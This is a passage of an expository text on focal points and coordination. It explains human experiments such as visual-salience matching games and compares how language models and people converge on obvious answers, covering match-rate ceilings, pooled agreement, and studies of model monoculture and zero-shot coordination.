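A designer would struggle to list every option in a photograph and its features. *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games* (Li and Camerer, 2022) avoided this by using an existing algorithm, the Salience Attentive Model. Its developers had trained it on pictures and records of where people looked during the first few seconds, when they had no particular task. Given a new picture, it scores every pixel by how likely it is to attract the eye. Li and Camerer did not adjust the algorithm to fit the choices in their games.

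In each game, two players saw the same picture and had six seconds to click on a point. They matched if their clicks were less than 216 pixels apart, which gives random clicks about a 7.1% chance of matching on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. In the matching game, both players earned money if they matched. In hide-and-seek, the seeker won by matching and the hider by not matching. The pictures included faces, city views, social scenes, nature and abstract art. Of the 151 participants, 29 played in a laboratory and the rest played online.

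People who wanted to match chose conspicuous points. On average, the algorithm scored their choices higher than 87% of the picture, compared with 50% for random clicks. The 87% figure isn't a match rate, because the top 13% of a picture is nearly twice the area in which a click would count as a match.

Li and Camerer could also predict which pictures would be easy. They counted the separate peaks in the algorithm's scores for each picture. Players matched about 75% of the time on pictures with one peak, but about 20% on those with seven. Across 40 pictures, the correlation between the number of peaks and the matching rate was −0.57, so the number of peaks accounts for about a third of the variation. The published abstract gives this as a correlation of 0.57 between predicted salience and successful matching. The working paper, Li and Camerer (2019), *Using Visual Salience in Empirical Game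 Theory*, gave 0.64.

Feedback also had a large effect. Players matched 64% of the time in rounds where they saw the other player's choice after each picture, and 35% in rounds where they didn't. The calculation with the peaks combined both kinds of round, so feedback may explain some of the variation that the peaks don't.

As with Wolff's four boxes, both players should in theory choose every place equally often, and seekers would then win 7.1% of the time. Seekers actually won 9%, and most of the extra wins came when both players clicked in the most conspicuous tenth of the picture. Some hiders found inconspicuous places, but others chose spots that attract the eye, where seekers were also most likely to look.

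Multiplying the payments by ten didn't change the seekers' success rate, and neither did removing the time limit. The second result is a little surprising, because extra time did help in another of Li and Camerer's experiments, in which people chose the more valuable of two sets of fruit. With ten seconds to decide, they made more mistakes when the less valuable set was more conspicuous. Without a time limit, they made few mistakes whichever set was more conspicuous.

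Li and Camerer explain players' choices with a cognitive hierarchy model in which level 0 players favour the points that the algorithm scores highly. Because the scores come from separate data on gaze, this partly answers Wolff's complaint that researchers assume what stands out instead of measuring it. When Li and Camerer fitted the model only to hide-and-seek choices, it predicted choices in the matching game only about 10% worse, on a standard measure of fit, than a version fitted to the matching choices themselves. But they couldn't tell from the data how many people reason at each level. Their preferred model implies that about 90% of seekers are at level 0, while a level-k model that fits about equally well implies that only 17% are.

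### Answers that depend on shared knowledge

The gaze algorithm doesn't account for what symbols mean, as Schelling's parachutist map shows. Li and Camerer gave the map to 61 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who earned $1 if their choices matched. The bridge got 59% of the choices, and the algorithm rated the area around it as one of the two most conspicuous places. But 25% chose a spot with an "x" on it, which the algorithm rated as barely conspicuous. The algorithm processed the mark only as two short crossing lines, whereas many students would have known that an x on a map can mark buried treasure.

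Li and Camerer also gave people online a written list of ten places on the map, without showing the map, and asked them to match. This time 49% chose the x and only 5% chose the bridge. An algorithm that needs a picture can't make a prediction for the list, and its prediction for the map would have been wrong for nearly everyone who saw the list.

Zuckerman and colleagues gave Schelling's grid of sixteen squares to 81 students who write from right to left. Forty chose the upper left corner, but 32 chose the upper right, which wasn't a focal point for Schelling's respondents. The researchers suspect that the direction of writing explains the difference. A program that always chose the upper left corner would have matched 59% of Schelling's group but 49% of this one.

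In an early trial of the money boards, 14 computer science graduate students tended to choose piles in the same row or column as the starting square, even when another pile was fewer moves away. Several worked in robotics, where turning a robot is best avoided, and they knew that their partners came from the same class. The board contained no information about the students' background or what they knew about their partners.

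A designer who knows about such a pattern can add it to the program by hand. In one version of the election task in Israel, the researchers replaced the candidates' numbers with surnames. The second candidate became Cohen, a common Israeli name, and the others became Brown, Jones, Mitchell and White. The second candidate's share of the choices rose from 16% to 27%. Giving that candidate a small fixed bonus for singularity improved the program's success rate by 9%, but the researchers had to know beforehand that Cohen would stand out to Israeli students.

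## How can a model's sense of the obvious be compared with people's?

Earlier programs usually gave one fixed answer per question, but a language model's answers vary, and they also depend on what you ask it to do. With the same list of options, you can ask a model to

- give its own answer, as in the pick task;
- match a person, as in the coordinate task;
- estimate what share of people would give each answer.

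Imagine a large group of people, each of whom has to meet a stranger from the group somewhere in a small town. Of these people, 60% go to the station, 25% to the market square and 15% to the museum. If you pair a model with one of them, it should say "station" every time. If the model is standing in for the whole group in a simulation, it should say "station" only 60% of the time. To estimate the shares, it has to write three numbers, once. (This isn't the guess task, which calls for a single answer.)

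### Why doing well at one task doesn't guarantee the others

People's favourite numbers poorly predict the numbers they choose when trying to match someone else, and the same is true of models. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models for a positive number. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they were simply picking a number, but 78.8% when they were trying to match another model.

Models can also describe a distribution of answers without being able to reproduce it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

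That description was easy because the researchers had supplied the numbers. Their harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the share of respondents choosing each answer with the model's shares, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different imaginary respondents, the distance was 0.46. When it estimated the shares directly, the distance was 0.22. In another test, which ran each pairing of a respondent and a question 50 times, 57% of the pairings produced the same answer every time.

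Jang and colleagues link this to training models to follow instructions. In three model families, the versions without that training had an average distance of about 0.2 from the shares they were told to produce, while the versions with it had distances of 0.34 to 0.54. Other training can reduce the problem. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) rewarded a small model for answers it gave too rarely and penalised it for those it gave too often. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of saying heads fell from 68% to 4%.

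If the aim is to match a randomly drawn person, though, giving the same answer every time isn't a fault, because the best strategy is always to give the most common answer. That strategy is a poor way to estimate the share of people who give each answer. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) calculated that an estimate with all its weight on people's most common answer was 0.712 from the true shares on average, compared with 0.363 for an estimate that gave every answer an equal share.

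A model's rank also depends on the task. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on surveys, economic games and related problems. Claude Opus 4.6 came 3rd and GPT 5.6 Sol came 4th on tasks scored one answer at a time, most of which were predictions about particular people. They came 9th and 11th on how well each model's combined answers reproduced the spread of human answers. Centaur-70B, a model trained further on data from psychology experiments, came 18th on the single answers and 2nd on the spread, but it came last when 17 of the models had to write down the share of people giving each answer directly.

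The two abilities are somewhat related: models' rankings for reproducing the spread and for writing it down had a correlation of 0.51. The tasks weren't coordination games, so the results show only that you can't assume a model that is good at one kind of prediction will be good at another.

To match people, a model only needs to identify the most common answer, and even a fairly good estimate of the shares may get that wrong. Suppose one model estimates 40% for the station, 35% for the square and 25% for the museum, and another estimates 42%, 45% and 13%. Both estimates are 0.20 from the true shares. If each model names the place it gave the highest share, the first answers "station" and matches 60% of people, while the second answers "square" and matches 25%.

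### The match rate and its ceiling

Let h(x) be the share of people who give answer x, and q(x) the share of the model's answers that are x. If you draw one person and one model answer at random, the chance that both are x is h(x) × q(x). Adding this up over all the answers gives the match rate:

M = Σ h(x) q(x)

Ballestero and colleagues use the same formula for the agreement between any two groups. Unlike the formula for agreement within a group, it has no "minus one", because drawing a person's answer doesn't remove anything from the model's answers.

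In the town example, two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. Here is how five imaginary models would do.

| What the model says | Agreement with itself | Match rate with people | Distance from people's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "station" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Always "square" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always "museum" | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
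| Each place as often as people do | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0 |
| Each place a third of the time | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.27 |

The model that always answers "museum" is perfectly consistent, but it matches people's answers less than half as often as a model that chooses at random. A model that perfectly imitates the group matches people exactly as often as they match each other, which is less often than a model that always answers "station".

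No model can do better than 0.60 here. To prove this for any question, let t be the share of people who give the most common answer. Every h(x) is at most t, so

M = Σ h(x) q(x) ≤ t Σ q(x) = t

because the model's shares add up to 1. A model reaches this ceiling if it always gives the most common answer (or, if there is a tie, any mixture of the tied answers).

The same argument shows that people's own agreement rate never exceeds the ceiling. If a second person replaces the model, then q(x) = h(x) and the inequality becomes Σ h(x)² ≤ t, with equality only if all the answers people give are equally common. In a sample of N people, the agreement rate c uses (m − 1)/(N − 1) in place of one of the two shares m/N. Since (m − 1)/(N − 1) is never larger than m/N, c can't exceed t either.

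A model can therefore match people more often than they match each other without any special insight, since a table of the most common answer to each question would also do so. A low match rate can also be a good result. If only 20% of people give the most common answer, a match rate of 0.20 is the best possible, while 0.50 is mediocre on a question where 90% of people agree. A match rate is much easier to interpret when researchers also report the ceiling and the rate at which people agree with each other.

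### What happens when you pool the answers

Another way to compare a model with people is to pool their answers and calculate the agreement rate across all of them. Aharon and colleagues do this with GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

Suppose half the pool comes from people and half from the model. If you draw two answers, there is about a one-in-four chance that both come from people, a one-in-four chance that both come from the model, and a one-in-two chance that you get one of each. So

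pooled agreement ≈ ¼ (people with people) + ¼ (model with model) + ½ (people with model)

The rule also follows from the shares. The pooled share of answer x is (h(x) + q(x))/2, and squaring it and summing over the answers gives ¼ Σ h(x)² + ¼ Σ q(x)² + ½ Σ h(x)q(x). The rule is approximate only because answers are drawn without replacement. With 50 answers from each side, the exact weights are 24.7%, 24.7% and 50.5%. The rule also works for normalised rates, since normalising only multiplies every term by the number of options.

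In the town example, people alone have an agreement rate of 0.445. Adding an equal number of model answers has the following effect.

| What the model says | Match rate with people | Pooled agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always "station" | 0.60 | 0.661 |
| Always "square" | 0.25 | 0.486 |
| Always "museum" | 0.15 | 0.436 |
| Each place a third of the time | 0.333 | 0.361 |

Adding the model that always says "square" raises agreement above the human level, although that model matches people far less often than they match each other. Adding the "museum" model barely changes the total. The "museum" model also looks better than the random model, although the random model matches people more than twice as often. The "square" and "museum" models each agree perfectly with themselves, which makes up for their poor agreement with people.

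Pooled agreement can still be useful if you also know how often the model agrees with itself. Rearranging the rule gives

match rate ≈ 2 × pooled agreement − ½ (people with people + model with model)

For the "museum" model, this is 2 × 0.436 − ½ × 1.445, or 0.15.

### Threats to a fair test

The test questions may already be in a model's training data. Aharon and colleagues use the Amsterdam and Nottingham lists, which Bardsley and colleagues published in 2010, so the data could also include the results or later papers about them. If a model chooses Mannheim from a list where the other cities are capitals, the answer doesn't show whether the choice came from that difference or from text identifying Mannheim as the focal point. New lists built on the same principle, with new human answers, would distinguish between these explanations.

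Ballestero and colleagues collected new answers from 301 people in the United States on 24 November 2025. Online participants can ask a chatbot for help, in which case their "human" answers come partly from a model. To discourage this, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, hid instructions in the web page that could expose a chatbot, and recorded when people switched browser tabs.

It also matters when a sample was collected and who was in it. Grand Central had almost disappeared from students' answers by 2005, so a model that named it today would match Schelling's respondents but few modern ones. Many of the classic experiments relied on students, whereas the average age in the new American sample was about 47. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that their human answers reflect particular groups at particular times. A model that rarely matches an old student sample may be bad at judging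 what people find obvious, or its answers may just be closer to those of a different group.

Small samples of people make the human shares noisy. If 60% of a population would say "station", a sample of 50 people could easily give a figure from 46% to 74%. The ceiling also tends to come out too high, because the most common answer in a sample is often one that chance has overrepresented. If a population splits evenly over three answers, the true ceiling is 33%, but in samples of 50 the leading answer gets about 40% on average. Asking the model more times doesn't reduce these errors, because they come from the human sample.

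The people in these experiments were also trying to match other people, whereas Aharon and colleagues and Ballestero and colleagues told models in their standard prompts that the partner was "another LLM" (large language model). Under those instructions, an answer unlike people's may be a sensible guess at what another model would say.

Ballestero and colleagues checked whether this matters by changing the partner to "another person". In the coordinate task, the models' agreement with copies of themselves rose by 0.009 on average, which could be due to chance. But this doesn't show that their answers stayed the same, because a model could switch from always answering "museum" to always answering "station" and its agreement with itself would stay at 1. The relevant test is whether the match rate with people changes.

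People may also have information that the model lacks. When Ballestero and colleagues asked for a month, 11% of the people who were just picking said November, but 36% of those trying to match did. The study took place in November, which made it an obvious month to agree on. January was the models' most common answer, at 51%, but their prompt didn't mention the date, so their failure to answer November is weak evidence that their sense of the obvious differs from people's.

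Finally, free answers have to be grouped before they can be counted. Ballestero and colleagues corrected spelling by hand, then used another model, GPT-5, to merge different names for the same thing. They did this separately for people and models, which works for measuring agreement within each group but can cause errors when comparing the two. In the coordinate task, for example, 15% of people's answers to "name a disease" were labeled "covid", and 14.7% of the models' answers were labeled "covid-19". Using only each group's five most common answers, the match rate is 9.7% if these labels count as different diseases and 11.9% if they count as the same one.

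Other cases are harder to settle. Some models named "cerulean" or "sky blue" when asked for a colour, and counting these as blue would make the models look more like people, many of whom said blue. Researchers need to apply the same rule to both groups, and preferably choose it before they see how it affects the score.

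## Do models agree with one another more than people do?

Ballestero and colleagues tested this with 301 people and 16 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them answered the same 12 open questions, which asked them to name things like a car manufacturer, a letter of the alphabet or a character trait. Of the people, 105 were asked to give any valid answer, 99 to try to give the same answer as a random partner, and 97 to try to give a different one. Each person earned $1 for taking part and could win another $1. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, for a total of 28,800 answers across all models.

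The table shows average agreement rates over the 12 questions.

| Who answered | Just picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Models agreed with one another more than people did under all three instructions. This helped them when the aim was to match and hurt them when the aim was to differ, as the researchers had predicted before collecting any data.

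The row for different models is the fairer comparison with people, because two copies of one model are more like a person who answers twice and forgets the first answer in between. Such a person would probably repeat themselves quite often. Two different models still matched 53% of the time, well above the 31% for people. Some of the 16 models are closely related (four come from the Chinese company DeepSeek), which probably raises the average a little. But even unrelated models tend to be trained on similar text, which Ballestero and colleagues expected to give them more focal points in common.

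### Habit or incentive?

As in the 1994 experiment on people, the picking task measures how often players agree out of habit, and the change from picking to matching is meant to measure how they respond to the reward. Ballestero and colleagues call this habitual agreement "primary algorithmic monoculture", and they use "strategic algorithmic monoculture" for cases where players adjust how much they agree because of a reward.

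Trying to match raised agreement by 17 percentage points for people, 14 for copies and 16 for different models. The models gained about as much as people did, and they were already ahead when picking. Copies led people by 44 points when picking and 41 when matching, while different models led by 23 and 22 points.

This subtraction can miss a response entirely, because copies can all switch to a new answer without agreeing any more than before. The models' large shift towards the number 1 shows that this is a practical problem.

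The comparison also has a small flaw. The prompts for matching and differing told the models to "think thoroughly" before answering, but the picking prompt didn't. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote no reasoning when picking and thousands of sentences when trying to match, and it agreed with itself less when trying to match. Perhaps longer reasoning led different copies to different answers. If so, the drop is weak evidence of how the model responds to a reward.

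Comparing matching with differing avoids this problem, because the two prompts were identical except for which outcome earned the reward. When models were trying to differ, agreement was 45 points lower between copies of the same model and 44 points lower between different models. This is strong evidence that most models respond to the incentive. However, the difference varied a lot from model to model, as in these six examples.

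| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Just picking | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 27% | 39% | 12% |

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave almost the same answer every time, whatever the instruction. It was the best of the 16 models at matching itself and by far the worst at differing. DeepSeek 8B was the only model whose copies didn't match significantly more often than people did.

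### Why is it hard for copies to differ?

When players win by giving different answers, their chance of winning is 1 minus their agreement rate. Copies of a model therefore won 73% of the time, and people won 96%.

Choosing at random works very well in this game, because a player who picks evenly from n options matches the other only 1/n of the time. Two players who chose evenly from the 12 months, the 26 letters and 100 answers to each of the other ten questions would agree only about 2% of the time. People came close to that rate. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will match its copy every time and lose, however obscure the answer is.

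To check whether the models could think of enough answers, Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 valid answers to each question (or all of them, for months and letters) and then choose one from their own list at random. Most models produced nearly full lists. When both players chose this way, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time and different models 4%. When only one player did and the other answered as in the main experiment, copies agreed 4% of the time, the same as people.

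The models had plenty of answers available and could have done much better with a simple procedure, but they didn't use it without help. They also weren't choosing very randomly from their lists, because copies would then have agreed much less than 12% of the time.

Raising the temperature is another way to add randomness. Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at the highest and lowest temperatures each allowed. Agreement rose in all three tasks at the lowest temperature and fell in all three at the highest, though the decreases could be due to chance. Even at these extremes, models were better than people at matching and worse at differing.

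The effect may have been modest because a strongly favored answer remains likely at higher temperatures. If a model gives "Toyota" a probability of 99% and "Volvo" 1% at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability of "Toyota" to about 91%, and two copies of the model still agree about 83% of the time.

The researchers also tried to make copies of the same model less alike by giving them personas. They drew 50 people from their human sample and told each model to answer as each of them, based on the person's age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. This moved the models' agreement rates closer to the human ones, but people were still clearly better at differing. Between different models, personas made matching harder without making differing any easier. These five facts evidently leave out much of what makes people's answers vary.

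Over several rounds, people can also avoid interfering with one another by settling into different roles. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared groups of models with earlier data on people. In the game, each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much.

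If the total was 100 too high, a human group lowered it by about 77 on average, while a group of models lowered it by about 139 and overshot. In human groups of 10 or more, 19% of players kept the same number throughout a game in which they knew the size of the error, leaving the adjustment to others. No model did this. The models tested were fairly old, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer ones may behave differently.

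### Five models and 75 prompts

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave 75 short prompts to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A model earned one point for each of the other four models that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 1.84 points per prompt out of a possible 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 1.64.

The author had expected more agreement among the models. They agreed on easy prompts such as "A capital in Europe" (Paris), and they all answered "pond" when asked for a minor lake. But they did not fully agree when asked for an island, a moon or an AI model.

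Together the five models earned 644 points. Each matching pair earns two points, so 322 of the 750 pairs of answers matched, or 43%. In the larger experiment, Ballestero and colleagues found a somewhat higher rate of 53% for different models, but the smaller experiment used harder prompts. Some, such as "A surprising word", were so vague that people might hardly ever give the same answer. The scoring was also stricter. The author ignored capital letters and punctuation but, unlike Ballestero and colleagues, didn't merge different names for the same thing.

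A score of 1.84 out of 4 may therefore be quite good, but the post has no human scores to compare it with. The models also never answered the prompts without trying to match, so the scores don't show how much of the matching came from habit and how much from the incentive to match.

The five models' scores were also close together, as were the scores in a much larger study. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games. Their coordination scores were all between 0.62 and 0.85, while their rates of cooperation, in games where a player can gain by betraying the other, ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. This suggests that models differ much less in their ability to coordinate than in their willingness to cooperate. However, the games had several rounds and players could see what had happened in earlier ones, so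 the coordination scores don't measure how well models agree without communicating on a first attempt.

### When two answers are equally obvious

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The paper is about agents that different developers have built separately and that must work together without practice. In one of its games, Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to work out which. They share all rewards and losses.

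Alice moves first. She can

- end the game, for a reward of 1;
- remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, at a cost of 5;
- turn on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, for free.

Bob can then guess the animal or decline to guess. He earns 10 if he guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and earns 0.5 if he declines.

If the players share a code, such as "light on means cat", they earn 10. "Light on means dog" would work just as well, and they have had no chance to choose between the two. If Alice removes the wall, they are sure of 10 − 5 = 5. Suppose she uses the light instead, and Bob reads it as she intends with probability p and guesses. They can then expect

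10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Unless Alice has good reason to think that Bob will use the same code, she should remove the wall.

Hayler and colleagues tested agents that choose their moves in words and agents that write a program to play both roles, Alice and Bob. Five models from 2025 each wrote six programs, and the researchers then paired Alices and Bobs from different programs.

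| Where Alice and Bob came from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 |

The figure for two programs by the same model is very uncertain because there were only three such pairs for each model. But the programs clearly worked well with themselves and badly with programs by other models. Some paired the words in their usual order, so that "on" meant cat and "off" meant dog. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which made "off" mean cat. Both rules are sensible, and a team reasoner might think of either. Sorting the animals alphabetically doesn't help if one player has the instructions in German, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

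The agents that played in words had similar trouble. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, so it did well with a copy of itself, but in one game GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog.

These results are compatible with the high agreement on open questions. Programs by different models ended 51% of their Cat & Dog games with a score of zero or less, and different models failed to match 47% of the time when naming cities in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues. These rates are similar, but matching half the time is far above chance when there are hundreds of cities to name, and no better than chance when there are only two ways to read a light. Cat & Dog also penalizes a mismatch, while players who name different cities only miss a reward.

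The labels also affect whether models agree. In another game, one player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which it is with action A or C. Action B is a safe choice worth 8. Two codes again work equally well, but this time nearly all the programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10. So models can agree on a code if one pairing stands out. They failed at Cat & Dog because they either didn't recognise that two pairings stood out about equally or didn't act on it.

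Models can also disagree when two good reasons for choosing conflict. Hayler and colleagues offered models a choice of levers. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different one had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, but Gemini 3 Pro chose the one that paid more.

The researchers didn't test people on Cat & Dog, so people might do no better at it. In a card game with available human results, agents playing in words did about as well as people.

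A short instruction to avoid arbitrary codes solved the problem in Cat & Dog. In all 16 combinations of four models as Alice and Bob, the agents then scored 5 in every game. But the instruction also stopped agents from developing a code when they had time to do so. In a ten-round version, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points without the instruction. With it, they averaged 50, because they bought the safe option in every round.

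### Newer models

More recent models still gamble on the light. Hayler and colleagues gave Alice's role to three models from 2026, set to high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%. All three removed it less often at low effort.

Other recent tests have looked at whether copies of a model can choose differently from one another. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single-round games and told them that their partner was the same model. They rotated the option labels so that a habit of choosing the first one wouldn't look like coordination. A score of 0 matched the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and 1 matched the best possible joint result.

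When both players gained by choosing differently, several small open models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two copies with identical prompts couldn't score that high, because if each independently chooses the first of two options with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. But the researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models may have used these roles to decide which player should choose which option.

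Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, show how much such differences matter. Four copies of a model each decided whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if the share taking part was close to a third. The prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters irrelevant to the task.

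When each copy had its own random identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as if each copy had decided independently with a one-in-three chance of taking part. When all four copies in a group had the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices would have matched in about 20% of groups. The copies apparently treated the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This is a reasonable way to get a one-in-three chance, but it gives the same result for every copy with the same identifier.

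Telling the copies to choose at random and independently of one another reduced the problem, but 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups still chose unanimously. Giving each copy a private random number worked much better. When Ezaki and colleagues did this, the copies took part if their number was below a third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers.

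## Do models choose what people choose?

Aharon and colleagues gave language models the lists from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments, 14 from each city, so you can compare the models' answers with those of people who saw the same options. The original samples were small, with around 50 participants.

The main analysis covers seven open models from 2024 and 2025: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The researchers ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. They used the pick, guess and coordinate tasks, starting with a prompt that gave no advice on how to choose.

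In the guess and coordinate tasks, the plain prompt described the partner as another model, not a person. So these results show whether models choose human focal points when the prompt doesn't mention people, but not how well models could predict people if asked to.

This table shows average normalised agreement rates under the plain prompt, where 1 is chance.

| Task | People | Llama models together | Qwen models together |
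|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family agreed with each other at least about as much as people did on every task. But when Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people in Nottingham clearly agreed more than the models did on the guess and coordinate tasks.

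The two verdicts differ because most pairs in the larger pool come from different families. If each of the seven models supplies the same number of answers, two answers drawn at random come from the same family with probability (3/7)² + (2/7)² + (2/7)² = 17/49, or about 35%. The other 65% of pairs combine answers from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. If the normalised rate were 2.3 within every family but only 1.3 between families, the rate for the whole pool would be 0.35 × 2.3 + 0.65 × 1.3, or about 1.65. That is well below the human rate of 2.18, even though the rate within each family is above it.

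The rate for a single family is relevant if all the players are Llama models, and the pooled rate is relevant if they could be any models. (Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperform single families in Nottingham, but in their own averages Llama does better than people on the coordinate task, and both families do slightly better on the guess task.) Neither rate measures how often a model would match a person, which depends on the options each chose.

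### Four lists from Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues examined several Nottingham lists in detail, including the three with the largest gaps between people and models.

| Options | What people chose | What models chose |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Two different options, about which they were divided |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually whichever option came first |
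| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | Mostly 2000, then 1981 | Often 1979 |
| Win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing, win a trophy | Win money | Most often win chocolate |

The answers about people are for those who were guessing or trying to match, except that for the years they cover guessing and picking.

When people were simply picking a time of the week, they favoured two of the options but also chose the others quite often. When they had to think about a partner, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models stayed with the same two options in both tasks, so they agreed more often than people did when simply picking, but less often when a partner was involved. A prompt about local culture led the models to choose Saturday night nearly every time, so they had the information needed to make that choice.

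On the list of places, people trying to match had a normalised agreement rate of 2.88, which with five options is a plain agreement rate of 0.576. This implies that between about 70% and 75% of them said Florida. The share would be about 70% if everyone else agreed on one other option, since the agreement rate would then be about t² + (1 − t)², where t is the share who gave the top answer. It would be about 75% if everyone else spread evenly over the other four options, since the agreement rate would then be about t² + (1 − t)²/4.

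A model that always chose Florida would therefore have matched at least 70% of these people. Always choosing the first option in a shuffled list would match 20%, because each of the five options comes first one time in five. Ontario was the only place outside the United States, but under the plain prompt neither people nor models often chose it for that reason. Nottingham players had also passed over the odd one out earlier, when they chose Paris over Calais.

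The question about prizes produced the sharpest difference. People's normalised rate rose from 1.46 when picking to 4.33 when trying to match, and by the same calculation about 93% of those trying to match must have said money. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when trying to match, so the instruction to match didn't help them. Their most common answer was chocolate, and a rate of 2.71 means it made up between 64% and 72% of their answers. Even if all their other answers had been money, a model would have matched a randomly drawn person at most 38% of the time, compared with 87% for two people.

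Aharon and colleagues think that Florida and money each stand out because of some distinctive attribute. If so, the attribute isn't simply being different from the rest, because models told to choose the most different option switched to Ontario and "win nothing". A simpler explanation for money is that almost everybody wants it, while tastes in champagne and chocolate vary. Wide appeal matters more when people are matching than when they are picking, because the option has to appeal to their partner too.

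### Why 1981?

Models often chose 1979 from the list of years because it is the only prime. The rule "choose the prime" leaves exactly one answer, as a team reasoner's rule should. But few people would notice that 1979 is prime, and even fewer would expect their partner to notice.

The human answers are also puzzling. The appeal of 2000 is easy to see, but 1981 was popular too, especially among people who were just picking, and 1980 came next. Aharon and colleagues suggest that these years were associated with significant events in Nottingham, but don't say which events. The only local event they mention is the football club Nottingham Forest winning the league in 1978, a year that was on the list but not among people's top three choices.

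People may have picked the year they were born. The list ends at 2000, which suggests that the experiment took place around then, and a student aged 19 or 20 at the time would have been born in about 1980 or 1981. In the 1994 experiment, pickers most often chose 1971, also a likely birth year for the students taking part.

If people picked 1981 because they were born that year, it should be less popular when they think about a partner, because a stranger has little reason to pick their birth year. If they picked it because of a famous local event, it should do at least as well with a partner in mind, because everybody in the room would know about the event. Since 1981 did best in the pick task, birth years are the better explanation, although only the participants' dates of birth could confirm it. When Aharon and colleagues prompted models to think about local culture, the models gave more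 weight to years with important events in Nottingham, which would be the wrong kind of clue if people were thinking of their birth years.

Aharon and colleagues also looked for general patterns by having GPT-5.2 label every option using the four properties Kraus and Rosenschein defined. In Amsterdam, people relied on extremeness when picking and guessing but moved towards uniqueness complement when trying to match, as they did when they switched to Mannheim. GPT-oss-120B spread its choices more evenly over the properties. In Nottingham, the model concentrated on centrality, while people used every property except uniqueness complement. These patterns are hard to weigh because "central" has no obvious meaning for a list of prizes or places, and a different labeller might have applied it to different options.

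### Adding a model to a group of people

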